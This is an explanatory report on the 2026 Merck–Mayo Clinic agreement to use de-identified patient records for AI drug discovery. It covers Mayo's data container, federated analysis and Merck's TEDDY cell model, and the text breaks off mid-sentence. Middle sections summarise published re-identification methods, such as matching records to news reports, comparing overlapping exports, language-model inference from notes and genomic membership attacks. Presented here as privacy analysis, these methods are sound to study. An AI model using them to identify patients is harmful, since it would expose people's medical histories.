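# The Merck and Mayo Clinic partnership on AI drug discovery

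## What did Merck and Mayo Clinic agree to do?

On 18 February 2026, the US drug company Merck and the hospital system Mayo Clinic announced a research agreement under which Merck will use Mayo's patient records, with identifying details removed, to search for new drugs. Merck contributes its own artificial intelligence models and its laboratories, while Mayo contributes the data, the computing environment that holds them, and advice from its doctors and scientists. Work starts with three diseases: inflammatory bowel disease, a lasting inflammation of the gut; atopic dermatitis, the most common form of eczema; and multiple sclerosis, in which the immune system attacks the insulation around nerve fibres in the brain and spinal cord.

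In their joint release, Merck (2026) and Mayo list the available data as laboratory results, medical images, clinical notes and molecular data, including genetic data. Different kinds of data about the same patients are together called multimodal data. Merck also gets access to registries, which track people with a given condition, and to biorepositories, which store blood and tissue. The parties count the biorepositories among the "platform data", so Merck may get only information about the samples rather than the samples themselves, but the wording is unclear.

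Merck gets access to patient data through Orchestrate, a new programme for drug and device companies run by Mayo Clinic Platform, the Mayo division that gives outside organisations controlled access to such data. Mayo generally requires outsiders to analyse the data inside its own environment and take out only approved results, a rule it calls Data Behind Glass. Some of the records come from hospitals abroad that share data with the Platform.

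The stated aims are to understand the diseases better, improve target identification and guide early development decisions. Target identification is the search for a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a drug could act on to treat a disease. Robert Davis, Merck's chief executive, said he hoped the work would ultimately improve "the probability of success for our programs". Gianrico Farrugia, Mayo's chief executive, spoke of redefining drug development. Neither gave a figure or a date for these hopes.

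### The two organisations

Merck, of Rahway, New Jersey, is one of the world's largest drug companies. It had sales of $65.0 billion in 2025, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. One cancer medicine, Keytruda, brought in $31.7 billion of that. Merck also sells vaccines, HIV and heart drugs, and animal medicines. The report describes no human medicine for any of the three diseases in the Mayo agreement, though Merck sells a tablet for dogs with one of them, atopic dermatitis.

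The Merck that signed with Mayo Clinic is the American company, which split from the German firm Merck KGaA, of Darmstadt, during the First World War. The two have no corporate connection today. Readers outside North America are likely to confuse them, because Merck KGaA owns the Merck name outside the United States and Canada, and the American company trades there as MSD. The confusion matters here because Merck KGaA, not the American company, sells the well-known multiple sclerosis drugs Mavenclad and Rebif.

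Mayo Clinic, of Rochester, Minnesota, is a nonprofit that treats patients, trains doctors and does medical research, according to its copy of the release. It does not manufacture drugs, so a company would have to develop, make and sell any medicine that comes out of the collaboration. Merck is the obvious candidate, but the parties have not said who would hold which rights.

### From target to approved drug

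Drug development usually begins with a claim that blocking or boosting a particular protein would help people with a particular disease. Chemists and biologists then look for a molecule that does this, and refine it until it is potent, reaches the right tissue and lasts long enough in the body. They test it on cells and in animals to see whether it works and what harm it does. All of this is preclinical work. If the results are good enough, the company asks a regulator (in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration) for permission to give the drug to people.

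Trials in people have three phases. In Phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can check its safety and find a workable dose. In Phase 2, usually with one hundred to several hundred patients, researchers get the first substantial evidence of whether the drug treats the disease. Phase 3 trials are larger, often with hundreds or thousands of patients, and compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment on a measure chosen in advance, called the primary endpoint. The company then submits the evidence to the regulator, which decides whether to approve the drug. The process commonly takes more than ten years from identifying a target to approval.

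Merck's drug tulisokibart shows how the choice of target can affect trial results years later. It is an antibody that blocks TL1A, a signalling protein of the immune system. Dean Li, Merck's research chief, reported its trial results on the company's August earnings call (LSEG StreetEvents, *Q2 2026 Merck & Co Inc Earnings Call*, 2026). In June, the drug met its primary endpoint, clinical remission, in a Phase 3 trial in ulcerative colitis, one of the two main forms of inflammatory bowel disease. Merck was still waiting for results from a second, larger Phase 3 study and planned to file for approval based on both. In Phase 2, the drug met its endpoint in hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease, but missed it in a form of lung scarring that accompanies systemic sclerosis.

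The same molecule, acting on the same target, did well in two diseases and not in a third. Li did not accept that the lung result disproved the idea behind the drug. He said he would look closely at the placebo group, since patients who don't get worse without treatment leave a drug little room to show a benefit. He may be right. Either way, whether a target is a good choice depends on the disease and the patients, and a company has to choose long before a trial can test that choice. Li said, for example, that Merck took tulisokibart into rheumatoid arthritis based on biomarker data (measurable signs of a biological process) and animal models.

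A little arithmetic shows why Davis put target identification and probability of success in one sentence. Probability of success is the chance that a programme at a given stage ends in an approved medicine. For a drug about to enter Phase 1, it is the product of the chances of getting through each remaining step:

P(approval) = P(Phase 1) × P(Phase 2) × P(Phase 3) × P(regulatory review)

For illustration, assume success rates of 50% for Phase 1, 30% for Phase 2, 60% for Phase 3 and 90% for regulatory review, which are close to the figures people in the industry usually quote. At those rates, 8.1% of the drugs that enter trials would be approved. Phase 2 has the lowest rate, and a wrong idea about the disease tends to show up there, because a drug can affect its target protein exactly as intended and still not help the patient. If better targets raised the Phase 2 rate from 30% to 40% and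 changed nothing else, 10.8% would be approved, or a third more drugs from the same number of starts. That gain would take years, since a drug for a target that Merck picked in 2026 would probably not have Phase 2 results until the 2030s.

Merck and Mayo say Mayo's data could inform target identification and "early development decisions", but they don't specify which decisions. In the industry, "early development" usually means the period around the first trials in people, when a company decides which disease to try first, which patients to enrol, and whether to continue. BioPharm International's *Merck–Mayo Clinic Partnership Aligns Clinical Data with AI Drug Discovery* (2026) adds that Merck wants more confidence in preclinical go/no-go decisions and that the partners aim to find biologically defined subgroups of patients. Both are sensible guesses, and the second fits the parties' talk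 of "more effective and tailored therapies", but neither is in the announcement, so neither should be treated as a commitment by Merck or Mayo.

### The wording of the announcement

A more important difference between the release and some press coverage is whether Merck already has virtual cell technology. A virtual cell model is an AI model meant to predict the state of a cell and how it responds to a change, such as a drug or a disabled gene. The release says the agreement joins Mayo's data and platform to Merck's "ambition to harness AI-enabled virtual cell technologies", which implies that Merck had not yet achieved this, or had not fully achieved it. TechTarget's *Merck, Mayo Clinic launch AI-driven drug discovery partnership* instead describes Merck as combining "its AI-powered virtual cell technology" with Mayo's platform. Applied Clinical Trials' *Merck, Mayo Clinic Link Clinical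 Data and AI* (2026) stays closer to the release and describes virtual cell modelling as an area in which Merck is investing. The announcement alone is not evidence that Merck had a working virtual cell in February 2026, let alone one that had helped to choose a target.

Merck will use the patient data "to support validation of AI models" and to help turn research findings into discovery and development plans. Validating a model means checking its predictions against data that were not used to build it. The parties do not mention training, which means adjusting a model until it fits the data. On a strict reading, then, Merck builds its models elsewhere and tests them on Mayo's records. That would be a more modest role for the data than training, but perhaps a more useful one, since it is hard to trust a model that nobody has checked against patient data.

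The press release leaves open whether Merck will also train models on Mayo's data. It says that Merck will "integrate" Mayo's clinical insights and genomic data sets, which could include training. Merck and Mayo do not identify the models that Merck will validate. At least some may not be virtual cell models, since those make predictions about cells, while clinical notes and scans describe whole patients. The press release also mentions Merck's investments in foundation models, which are AI models that developers train on a large general dataset and then adapt to particular tasks, and in spatial biology, which maps where in a tissue particular genes or proteins are active. It does not connect these investments to any specific work with Mayo.

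Merck and Mayo call the agreement Mayo's "first strategic collaboration of this scale with a global biopharmaceutical company", which compares it with Mayo's work with every other large drug company. Applied Clinical Trials and BioPharm International report this claim correctly. TechTarget misreports it as the much smaller claim that this is Mayo's first partnership of this magnitude with Merck, and adds that the two have worked together many times before. Outsiders can't check Merck and Mayo's claim because the two give no measure of scale.

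### What the parties have not disclosed

The announcement contains almost none of the terms one would need to judge the agreement as a piece of business, and few of those one would need to judge it as science. Merck and Mayo left out:

- **The price.** They do not give the amount Merck pays, or whether it pays in fees, in milestone payments or in a share of later sales. Merck is not always so reticent. In June, Maddox (2026), in *Merck inks $510M biobucks data generation partnership with Protillion*, could put a figure of up to $510 million on a deal with a small AI drug design company. ("Biobucks" is trade slang for a headline total that includes payments which fall due only if the work succeeds.)
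- **The length.** There is no end date and no term of years.
- **Exclusivity.** Mayo may or may not be free to offer the same data, on the same three diseases, to Merck's competitors.
- **Ownership of discoveries.** If Merck finds a target in Mayo's records, it is unclear who may patent what, and whether Mayo shares in the proceeds. For comparison, when Merck agreed in November to work with the drug design company Isomorphic Labs, the companies did announce who would do what afterwards: Merck takes on the development, manufacture and sale of any products, as Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026) reports.
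- **The number of patients**, in total or for each disease.
- **The models**, whether Merck's own or the "advanced AI tools" that Mayo supplies through Orchestrate.

The most important missing detail for the science is probably the number of patients. A total for the whole Platform would not be enough, because target identification depends on how many people with a given disease, such as multiple sclerosis, have both molecular measurements and a long clinical record. That number could be far smaller than the number with the diagnosis.

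Merck could be paying Mayo a lot of money by a hospital's standards, even though no price has been published. US securities rules require a listed company to file contracts that are material to it, but a data agreement would have to be enormous to be material to a company with $65 billion in sales.

### What has emerged since

By early December 2026, Merck had not told investors of any target, model or research result from the partnership, and news outlets had not reported any.

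Davis mentioned the agreement once, on 30 April, in Merck's *First-Quarter 2026 Sales and Earnings Prepared Remarks* (2026). He brought it up in a passage on AI, after a multi-year partnership with Google Cloud and an expanded one with Tempus AI, which works with Merck on cancer medicine. He described its benefits as still to come, saying it "will allow" Merck to use Mayo's clinical insights and genomic data at scale. He did not name the three diseases or refer to virtual cells. Li, who spoke later, used his time to discuss medicines already on the market, in trials or under regulatory review.

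Mayo did not come up on the August call, though twelve analysts asked questions, several of them about tulisokibart. When Merck reported its third quarter on 29 October, Davis singled out cancer research in *Our Q3 2026 financial results* (2026).

We would expect Merck to be silent at this stage whether the project were going well or had barely begun. Ten months is a short time in target identification, and a company that has found a promising target has good reason to keep quiet until it has filed for a patent. Investors also care far more about a Phase 3 result than about a data agreement whose first drug, if there is one, is many years away.

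## How can Merck study Mayo's patient data without taking them away?

Under the Data Behind Glass rule, the records stay on computers that Mayo controls, and Merck's scientists work on them over a secure connection. They can count patients, run statistical analyses, and train or test AI models. How much the rule limits Merck depends mainly on which results Mayo lets Merck take out, and on whether Merck may combine the patient data with its own laboratory measurements.

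### What the Platform holds

In February 2026, Mayo Clinic opened the data of Mercy, a chain of 55 hospitals in the American Midwest, to outside researchers. Mayo said at the time that the Platform held data on more than 15.2 million patients, counting Mercy's and its own. *Launching Insights* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study by Mayo staff, had given smaller figures for the two organisations in April 2025. Mayo Clinic Platform's home page, *Powered by Platform*, gave a third set of figures in November 2026.

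| Date | Source | Patients | Images | Laboratory results | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Yu and colleagues | 13.6 million | 3.9 billion | 2.7 billion | 1.25 billion |
| February 2026 | Mayo Clinic | 15.2 million | 12.6 billion | 3.2 billion | 1.65 billion |
| November 2026 | Mayo Clinic Platform | not given | about 8.5 billion (sum of the types listed) | 3.2 billion | 1.65 billion |

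These figures are not very consistent. The number of images more than triples in ten months while the number of patients grows by 12%, and then the image count falls by a third. Mayo has probably changed what it counts. A single CT scan can contain hundreds of images, so the totals are also a poor guide to how many people were scanned.

Some published numbers measure something else. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mayo Clinic Platform doubles ecosystem size* reports that the Platform "connects to 56 million patient lives", which seems to include everyone treated by hospitals that use its tools, whether or not a researcher can analyse their records. Maneesh Goyal, the Platform's chief operating officer, said in a February 2026 interview, MedCity News' *COO of Mayo Clinic Platform Believes De-identified Data Leads to Loss*, that Mayo had about 100 petabytes (100 million gigabytes) of records and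 had de-identified about 28 petabytes. That doesn't mean 28% of patients are available, because a few scans take up more space than a lifetime of notes.

The pool of data has also grown since Merck signed. In July 2026, Mayo Clinic added data from Einstein Hospital Israelita in São Paulo. Mayo said its hospital network, Mayo Clinic Platform_Connect, had eight members in seven countries, including hospitals in Canada, Israel, Kenya and South Korea. Not every member's data are necessarily ready to use, since Einstein was a founding member but its data weren't added until 2026.

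None of these counts shows how many patients have genetic data or any of Merck's three diseases. Some hints appear on the November home page, which lists a biobank, research registries, a brain bank and 1.7 million images from gut endoscopy, a procedure doctors use to judge how inflamed the bowel is.

The data may not include head scans, which matter for multiple sclerosis because doctors follow the disease largely through MRI scans of the brain and spinal cord. In mid-2025, Mayo Clinic Platform labelled the CT and MRI images in Discover, its general data service, as "non-head". Mayo gave no reason, but it probably left out head scans because software can rebuild a recognisable face from them. The newer home page does not have this label, either because Mayo has found a way to include head scans or because it has dropped the detail.

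### Inside the container

Companies pay for Orchestrate by subscription, according to Goyal. Before any analysis starts, Mayo Clinic Platform and the company agree on the scope, design a programme with Mayo's experts, sign a contract and set up the technology. At least in the Platform's early years, an internal Mayo task force called One Table also reviewed requests for data and reported to Mayo's board of governors, two Platform leaders explained for the National Academy of Medicine's *Case Study* (2022).

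Mayo keeps two copies of its records in Google's cloud. It uses the identified copy for its own operations and opens the de-identified copy to outsiders. Google runs the computers, but Mayo holds the encryption key, so Google can't read either copy on its own.

The fullest public account of the rules for outsiders is Mayo Clinic Platform's *Data Behind Glass*, a white paper from 2023. Under those rules, a project goes roughly like this:

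1. Mayo sets up a private workspace for the customer and controls who can log in. In the version that Yu and colleagues used, researchers could assemble a group of patients with a point-and-click tool, look up what each table contained, and then write ordinary R or Python code.
2. The customer brings its own software. Mayo reviews the code and approves it before the customer can run it. The customer may not import data.
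3. The software runs inside the container, on groups of patients that Mayo has approved.
4. The customer asks to export a result. The result must describe groups rather than individuals, and it must fit a reporting format that Mayo controls.
5. Mayo reviews the export and releases it only if it meets a threshold for aggregated data.

Mayo has not published the threshold. If it were ten patients, Merck could export the finding that 212 of 640 patients with Crohn's disease, the other main form of inflammatory bowel disease, needed surgery, but not a line about three patients with a rare mutation.

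A well-known weakness of a threshold like this is that two results can both pass it and still reveal something about one patient when compared. If Merck exported the result for 640 patients and later for 639 of the same patients, and the number of surgeries fell from 212 to 211, the difference would reveal that the patient left out had surgery. To catch this, a reviewer has to compare each export with the earlier ones, and Mayo doesn't say whether its reviewers do so.

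Trained AI models are harder to check than tables, because a model can memorise individual examples from its training data and nobody can count the patients behind each of its millions of internal numbers. In the National Academy's account, outsiders may leave with a "finished algorithm", but the white paper mentions only aggregated results in a set format. If Merck couldn't take out a model it had trained on Mayo's records, it would have to keep paying for the workspace to keep using the model.

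### Data that stay at other hospitals

Each Connect hospital keeps its data in its own container instead of sending its records to Mayo. In a process called federated analysis, the customer's software sends the same query to all of the hospitals and combines the answers.

The arithmetic is easy when Merck has a simple question, such as how often a drug brings ulcerative colitis into remission. If one hospital reports 120 remissions among 400 patients and another reports 50 among 100, the software adds the counts and gets 170 out of 500, or 34%. It needs the counts because averaging the two hospitals' percentages (30% and 50%) would wrongly give 40%.

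Training a model this way takes many rounds. In the standard method, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends back the model's adjusted internal numbers, or weights. A central computer averages them in proportion to the number of patients, sends the average out again, and repeats:

new weights = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Here wₖ stands for the weights from hospital k, nₖ for its number of patients and n for the total. In the example above, the first hospital would count for 0.8 and the second for 0.2. Mayo hasn't published the details of its own method.

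All this works only if the hospitals record the same things in the same way, so Mayo requires its partners to follow a common data standard. Someone treated at two hospitals also looks like two people in the data. Mayo planned to tackle this during 2026 with tokenization, which links a patient's de-identified records from different places. That would be useful for studying multiple sclerosis, because the disease lasts for decades and patients move.

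Customers who only want to test a finished model can use a separate process. The developer keeps the model and the hospital keeps the data, while encrypted software on each side exchanges parts of both. Neither side sees the other's material, and the developer gets a report on how well the model performed. In limited cases, the developer instead sends Mayo an encrypted copy of the model, and Mayo tests it without being able to read it, then deletes it.

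This route suits the validation of AI models, the one use of the data that Merck and Mayo spelled out in February. Merck could test a valuable model without showing it to Mayo. But Merck may learn from a performance report that its model is wrong without learning which patients the model got wrong, and those errors are often what a developer most wants to see.

### Can Merck add its own data?

According to the white paper, Mayo's contracts forbid customers to mix Platform data with any other data, "regardless of environment". Read literally, this rule would stop Merck from combining its own data with Mayo's, whether inside the container or on Merck's own systems. That would be awkward for a partnership meant to connect patient records with models of cells, because Merck would want to compare measurements of cells after a deliberate change, such as switching off one gene (perturbation data),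 with what happens in patients.

Other accounts of the rule are looser, or at least less clear. The summary of the National Academy's case study describes collaborators as linking to Mayo's data or supplementing them with their own. According to the main text, Mayo forbids only combinations that could raise the risk of re-identification. On its Discover page, Mayo responds to the question of whether customers can bring their own patient data by saying that they can use their own "tools, ontologies, and codes". This seems to mean that they can't bring patient data.

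The ban is meant to stop anyone from identifying patients. Measurements on a standard laboratory cell line can't help anyone do that, so Mayo would lose little by exempting them. Merck's contract is also three years newer than the white paper, and Merck and Mayo describe it as the first of its scale, so Merck may well have negotiated different terms. Merck and Mayo mention no rule on mixing data in their announcement.

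Even under a strict ban, Merck could do much of its work on drug targets, because that work can join data by gene instead of by patient. For example, Merck might find, inside the container, that people with Crohn's disease need surgery more often if they carry a variant that makes a certain gene more active. It could then export a table with one row per gene. Another table at Merck might show that switching off the same gene in immune cells reduces an inflammatory signal. Neither table contains individual patients' records, but together they suggest a drug that blocks the gene's protein. A lawyer could argue that the exported table is still "Platform data", but under that reading there would be little point in exporting anything.

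Merck might also train a model on its own cell data and bring the model into the container to run on patients' molecular measurements. Mayo allows code in after review but doesn't allow imported data, so it would have to decide which of the two the model counts as. A strict ban on imported data would clearly rule out training a single model on patient records and Merck's cell experiments together.

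### Collecting new samples

Goyal described another way to combine clinical and molecular data, using inflammatory bowel disease as his example. A company and Mayo search the de-identified records for suitable patients. A Mayo specialist in the disease joins the project and helps define the group. After an ethics board approves the study, Mayo recruits the patients and takes new tissue samples. Mayo's laboratories then analyze the tissue's genes and proteins, the chemical marks on its DNA that affect gene activity, and its appearance under the microscope. Mayo adds the results to each patient's long-term record, de-identifies the combined data, and lets the company explore them for drug targets.

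He was explaining Orchestrate in general. Neither he nor Merck has said that Merck will do this, but Mayo Clinic advertises both biological samples and this kind of profiling as part of the programme.

Collecting new samples from Mayo patients would appeal to Merck because the molecular data would be produced within Mayo's systems, so nobody would have to import them. Merck could also choose what to measure, whereas old records contain only what doctors needed at the time. But this would be slower than searching existing records, which can cover thousands of patients in a day. Recruiting and sampling a few hundred would probably take many months.

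Merck picks patients from records without names, yet Mayo then invites those same people to take part. The US Department of Health and Human Services explains how this can be legal in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2021). A hospital may keep a code that links a de-identified record to the patient, as long as it doesn't derive the code from the patient's details or reveal how the code works. Mayo can therefore identify the patients, while the records remain anonymous to Merck.

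### How Mayo disguises the records

The US health privacy law, HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996), offers hospitals two ways to de-identify data.

Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, record numbers, full-face photographs, most places smaller than a state, and every part of a date except the year. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone.

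Under expert determination, a specialist in statistics judges whether the expected recipient could identify anyone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The specialist must find the risk "very small" and document why. HHS sets no numerical limit for that risk. Some experts put an expiry date on their certificates because computers improve and more information becomes public.

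HHS acknowledges that some risk remains under both methods. Once the data meet either standard, HIPAA's privacy rule no longer restricts their use, so it doesn't require Mayo to ask patients before opening the data to a drug company.

Mayo uses expert determination, and Goyal considers Safe Harbor too weak on its own. Expert determination also lets Mayo keep more of the timing in a record. Mayo shifts all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days. For example, a patient's colitis might flare on 3 March, and the patient might start a drug on 17 March and be in remission on 9 June. Shifted back by 41 days, the dates become 21 January, 4 February and 29 April. Every date is false, but the drug still starts 14 days after the flare and remission still follows 84 days later. Safe Harbor would leave only the year, so researchers couldn't tell whether the drug came before the remission.

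Date shifting fails if a reader can work out one real date in the record. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which describes a de-identification program for clinical notes, lists this as a limitation. If a note mentions a named hurricane, for example, a reader can look up when it struck, calculate the shift and undo it for the whole record.

Names are harder to remove because doctors type them anywhere in their notes. Mayo developed its de-identification software with the data analytics company nference, which also supplies the technology behind the de-identified data in Orchestrate. The software uses neural networks and hand-written rules to find identifiers, and replaces each with an invented one. If it misses a real name, a reader can't easily tell that name from the fake ones around it.

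John Halamka, the Platform's president, and his colleague Paul Cerrato report in *Identifying the Best De-Identification Protocols* that the software found 99.4% of the identifiers in 10,000 Mayo notes. That is a good score, but if each of the Platform's 1.65 billion notes contained just one identifier, the software would still miss about 10 million. Most would be harmless on their own, such as a stray date, but Halamka and Cerrato give the example of a telephone number with a misplaced space, which a person could still dial. Mayo's staff also had to look for descriptions that identify a person without a name, such as "a star quarterback" of a named team.

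The true miss rate may be higher than the measured one, because tests don't count an identifier as missed if the people who marked up the notes also overlooked it. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital that trained staff had already marked up by hand. The models removed 414 items that the staff had not marked. An expert checked 49 of these, and all were real identifiers, mostly local abbreviations and building names.

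Results at one hospital may also not carry over to another. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained system that found only 39% of the names in another hospital's nursing notes, where simple dictionary programs found 97%. Mayo's 99.4% is therefore weak evidence about notes from São Paulo or Seoul, which are also in other languages.

### How a record without a name can identify someone

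Suppose the names are all gone. Take a database of 15 million patients, and a man with multiple sclerosis whom a colleague knows slightly. The colleague knows that he lives in Arizona, that doctors diagnosed him in 2014, and that he also has ulcerative colitis. Assume, with made-up but not absurd figures, that 1 patient in 300 has multiple sclerosis, that 1 in 4 of those is male, that 1 in 20 received the diagnosis in 2014, that 1 in 200 also has ulcerative colitis, and that 1 in 10 lives in Arizona. If these facts are independent of each other, the expected number of matching patients is:

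15,000,000 × 1/300 × 1/4 × 1/20 × 1/200 × 1/10 ≈ 0.31

If the man is in the database, the chance that nobody else matches is about e^(−0.31), or 73%. The colleague could then read the rest of his record. Safe Harbor allows all five facts to remain, including the state and the year. Without the state and the year of diagnosis, about 62 patients would match, and the colleague couldn't tell which record was his.

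The National Academy reports that Mayo addressed this problem with a "bin size" of 10, which meant that a record had to look as if it could belong to any of at least ten people. The privacy commissioner of Ontario has used a similar limit, a risk of 0.09, or about one in eleven, according to *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026). Such limits depend on correctly guessing what an outsider might know.

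Outsiders often know something about a patient from the news. Palacios and colleagues cite a study of Washington State hospital records that had no names or addresses. Researchers took newspaper reports about 81 named patients and matched 35 of them to a single record each. Goyal used a similar case, a car accident that the press had covered, to explain date shifting.

Language models make it possible to try to identify patients from de-identified notes on a larger scale. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They removed identifying details with a standard program and trained a model to guess six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and local income level, and the year and month of the note. Then they looked up everyone who matched the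 guesses and picked one person at random. At best, they picked the right patient 0.34% of the time (about 1 in 300), compared with about 1 in 11,000 when they guessed the most common answers. The diagnosis alone was somewhat predictive of the borough.

One in 300 is a low rate, and it assumes an attacker with a full list of the hospital's patients. But the model was BERT, a small one from 2018, and a real attacker would use other clues instead of picking at random. Jiang and colleagues also apply their rate to the urban population of the United States and estimate that more than 800,000 people are exposed. That doesn't follow, because more people in a larger population fit the same six facts, which lowers the chance of picking the right one.

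Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, found a much higher rate at Weill Cornell Medicine. Their model matched 9% of redacted notes to the right person among several thousand heart-failure patients. But they trained it on notes and patient profiles from the same hospital and chose the notes that contained the most profile details, so the 9% is closer to a worst case than to the risk for an ordinary note.

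### Genomes

Researchers can't disguise a genome by replacing it with a fictitious one, because they want to study the real variants. Cho (2024), in *Privacy of single-cell gene expression data*, notes that 30 to 80 independent single-letter variants are enough to single out a person. A person can have zero, one or two copies of each variant, so 30 variants allow 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, patterns.

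Measurements of gene activity can also identify people. Cho discusses a 2024 study by Walker and colleagues of single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is in individual cells and produces the kind of data one would want for a model of the cell. Some DNA variants raise or lower the activity of particular genes, so gene activity can be used to guess which variants a person has. Walker and colleagues guessed less than 62% of the variants correctly, yet they could match over 80% of the samples to the right person's DNA by combining many weak clues.

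To put a name to such a sample, an attacker needs the person's DNA from another source. Drug companies often have DNA from volunteers in their trials, and some of those volunteers could be Mayo patients. Mixing Merck's data from trial volunteers with Mayo's records is therefore risky, and Mayo would have good reason to keep the ban for those data, though Merck's measurements on laboratory cell lines may be harmless to mix in.

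Genetic data also complicate the review of exports. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) describes Homer's attack, an older finding that someone with summary statistics on many genetic variants can infer whether a particular person was in the group by adding up a weak signal from each variant. This gets harder as the group grows, so requiring a minimum number of patients helps, but a minimum as low as ten would not prevent the attack if the export covered thousands of variants. The paper examines embeddings, the lists of numbers with which an AI model summarises a stretch of DNA, and tests whether an attacker can rebuild the DNA from them and pick the person out of a panel of candidates. Its main test favours the attacker by assuming they know exactly where in the genome each stretch belongs. Even so, Mayo's reviewers would be wrong to approve a file of embeddings without scrutiny because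 it looks harmless.

However, *A decade of research on genetic privacy*, a review of work at Vanderbilt University, concludes that the risk from such attacks in properly maintained databases is "at present not significant", though not trivial.

### How much the container helps

The attacks on notes and genomes all require both the de-identified records and information about named people. Mayo's container keeps the two apart, because Merck can't bring in a list of names or take out a patient's record. Merck's contract presumably also forbids it to try to identify anyone, as the white paper says of customers in general. This makes the container safer than handing out files. The legal position also depends on the setting, because an expert judges the risk for a particular recipient in a particular setting and may approve records for use inside the container that would be too risky to release.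 Yu and colleagues could not share their raw data because the expert's certificate didn't allow it.

The container can't stop people from remembering what they read, so it matters whether Merck's scientists can look at individual records. Mayo has given two different answers. According to the 2023 white paper, customers "may view individual record-level de-identified data" but not remove them, and in mid-2025 Mayo still invited customers on its Discover page to "drill down to row level". In February 2026, Goyal told MedCity News that "no individual patient record is visible".

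Mayo may have tightened the rule, or Orchestrate may be stricter than Discover. Goyal may also have meant only that no identifiable record is visible. If he meant it literally, Merck's scientists have to write software for records they can't inspect, which is hard with messy data like clinical notes. If the older rule still holds, someone at Merck could read about a patient on one screen and search the news on another, and only the contract would forbid it.

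## What are Merck's virtual cell models, and how do they work?

Merck brings its own AI models to the agreement with Mayo. The only cell models it has described in detail are a family called TEDDY (Transformer for Enabling Drug Discovery), which scientists at Merck and the consulting firm BCG presented at a machine learning workshop in 2025. Merck did not name TEDDY in the February announcement, and neither Merck nor Mayo has said whether they use it with Mayo's data, but it is still the best public evidence of how Merck models cells.

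TEDDY turns the gene activity of one cell into lists of numbers. Simpler software can use these to work out the cell's type or whether it came from a sick person. Most people in the industry now want a virtual cell to predict how a cell responds to a change. TEDDY's developers did not train it to do this, so it is debatable whether it counts as a virtual cell model.

### From simulation to prediction

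The most ambitious version of a virtual cell is a full simulation, in which a scientist could block a protein and the program would calculate all the effects. Nobody can do this for a human cell. *Virtual Cells*, a paper on simulation in drug discovery, describes simulating even a bacterium as daunting and says the full complexity of cells like ours is beyond current capabilities.

Much of the industry has therefore settled for a narrower kind of virtual cell, according to GEN's *virtual cells go multiscale to predict complex biology*. When a gene is active, the cell copies it into RNA, and a sequencing machine can count the copies. This kind of model takes the RNA counts of an undisturbed cell and the name of a gene to switch off, and predicts the new counts. It leaves out most of a cell's biology, including its shape, its neighbours and most of what its proteins do.

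Developers often build such a model in two stages. They first train it on data from a huge number of undisturbed cells, so that it learns which genes tend to be active together, and then on data from experiments in which researchers deliberately changed the cells. Google DeepMind and university researchers did this with a model they released on 1 December 2026. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh et al., 2026) describes training on 564 million cell profiles, followed by ten datasets of deliberate changes. TEDDY corresponds to the first stage.

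### How TEDDY represents a cell

The data came from CELLxGENE, a public collection of single-cell RNA measurements. When the team downloaded it in June 2024, it held 160 million cells from 24,000 donors, covering 122 diseases (Chevalier, Ghosh and colleagues, *TEDDY*, 2025). They discarded cells that looked damaged or dying, which left 116 million from humans and mice.

TEDDY was trained on 116 million cells, but the number of distinct cells is probably much smaller. Only 70 million of the original 160 million cells came from primary datasets, so at least 46 million of the training cells must have come from other datasets. Most cells in CELLxGENE's non-primary datasets are second copies, which appear when one team reanalyses another's data.

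For each cell, the raw data are a count for every gene. TEDDY doesn't use the counts directly. Here is an imaginary immune cell from the gut with only five active genes:

| Gene | Count, scaled to a total of 10,000 | Typical count when active | Ratio | Rank | Rank on a scale from 1 to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNF | 200 | 40 | 5.0 | 1 | 1 |
| CD3E | 1,200 | 300 | 4.0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| IL7R | 600 | 300 | 2.0 | 3 | 0 |
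| ACTB | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 4 | −0.5 |
| B2M | 3,000 | 4,000 | 0.75 | 5 | −1 |

ACTB and B2M have the highest counts, but they are highly active in almost every cell, so their counts are little help in distinguishing this one. Dividing each count by the gene's typical count moves these two genes to the bottom and TNF, an inflammatory signal that several bowel disease drugs block, to the top. The cell is then represented as a ranked list: TNF, CD3E, IL7R, ACTB, B2M.

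Ranking makes it easier to combine data from laboratories whose machines count differently, but it loses information about amounts. If this cell made ten times as much TNF, the list would be the same, even though the difference would matter a great deal to a doctor treating colitis.

Real cells have hundreds to thousands of active genes, but TEDDY accepts at most 2,048 of them. Merck scientists later found that this limit cuts off data for 43% of the cells in CELLxGENE (Sadashivaiah, Dasoulas and colleagues, 2026, *Better Models, Faster Training*). When the genes are ranked, the ones lost are presumably the lowest-ranked.

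### What TEDDY has to predict

In TEDDY-G, one of the two variants, the training software hides 15% of the genes in each list at random, and the model has to predict them. If the software hides CD3E in the example, the model receives TNF, a blank, IL7R, ACTB and B2M, and assigns a probability to each of the 48,308 entries in its vocabulary. CD3E is a marker of T cells, and IL7R is common in T cells too, so a well-trained model should give CD3E a fairly high probability.

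TEDDY is a transformer, the same type of neural network used in chatbots. For each gene, it calculates how much weight to give every other gene in the list, then uses those weights to update the numbers that represent the gene. The largest TEDDY model repeats this through 24 layers and has about 400 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

TEDDY's second task, which most earlier models of this kind lacked, is to predict the donor's disease and sex, the tissue and the cell type. The 43 labels are broad. For example, the disease label can be "immune", "brain", "cancer" or "healthy", but not "multiple sclerosis".

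Training lowers the sum of the penalties for both tasks:

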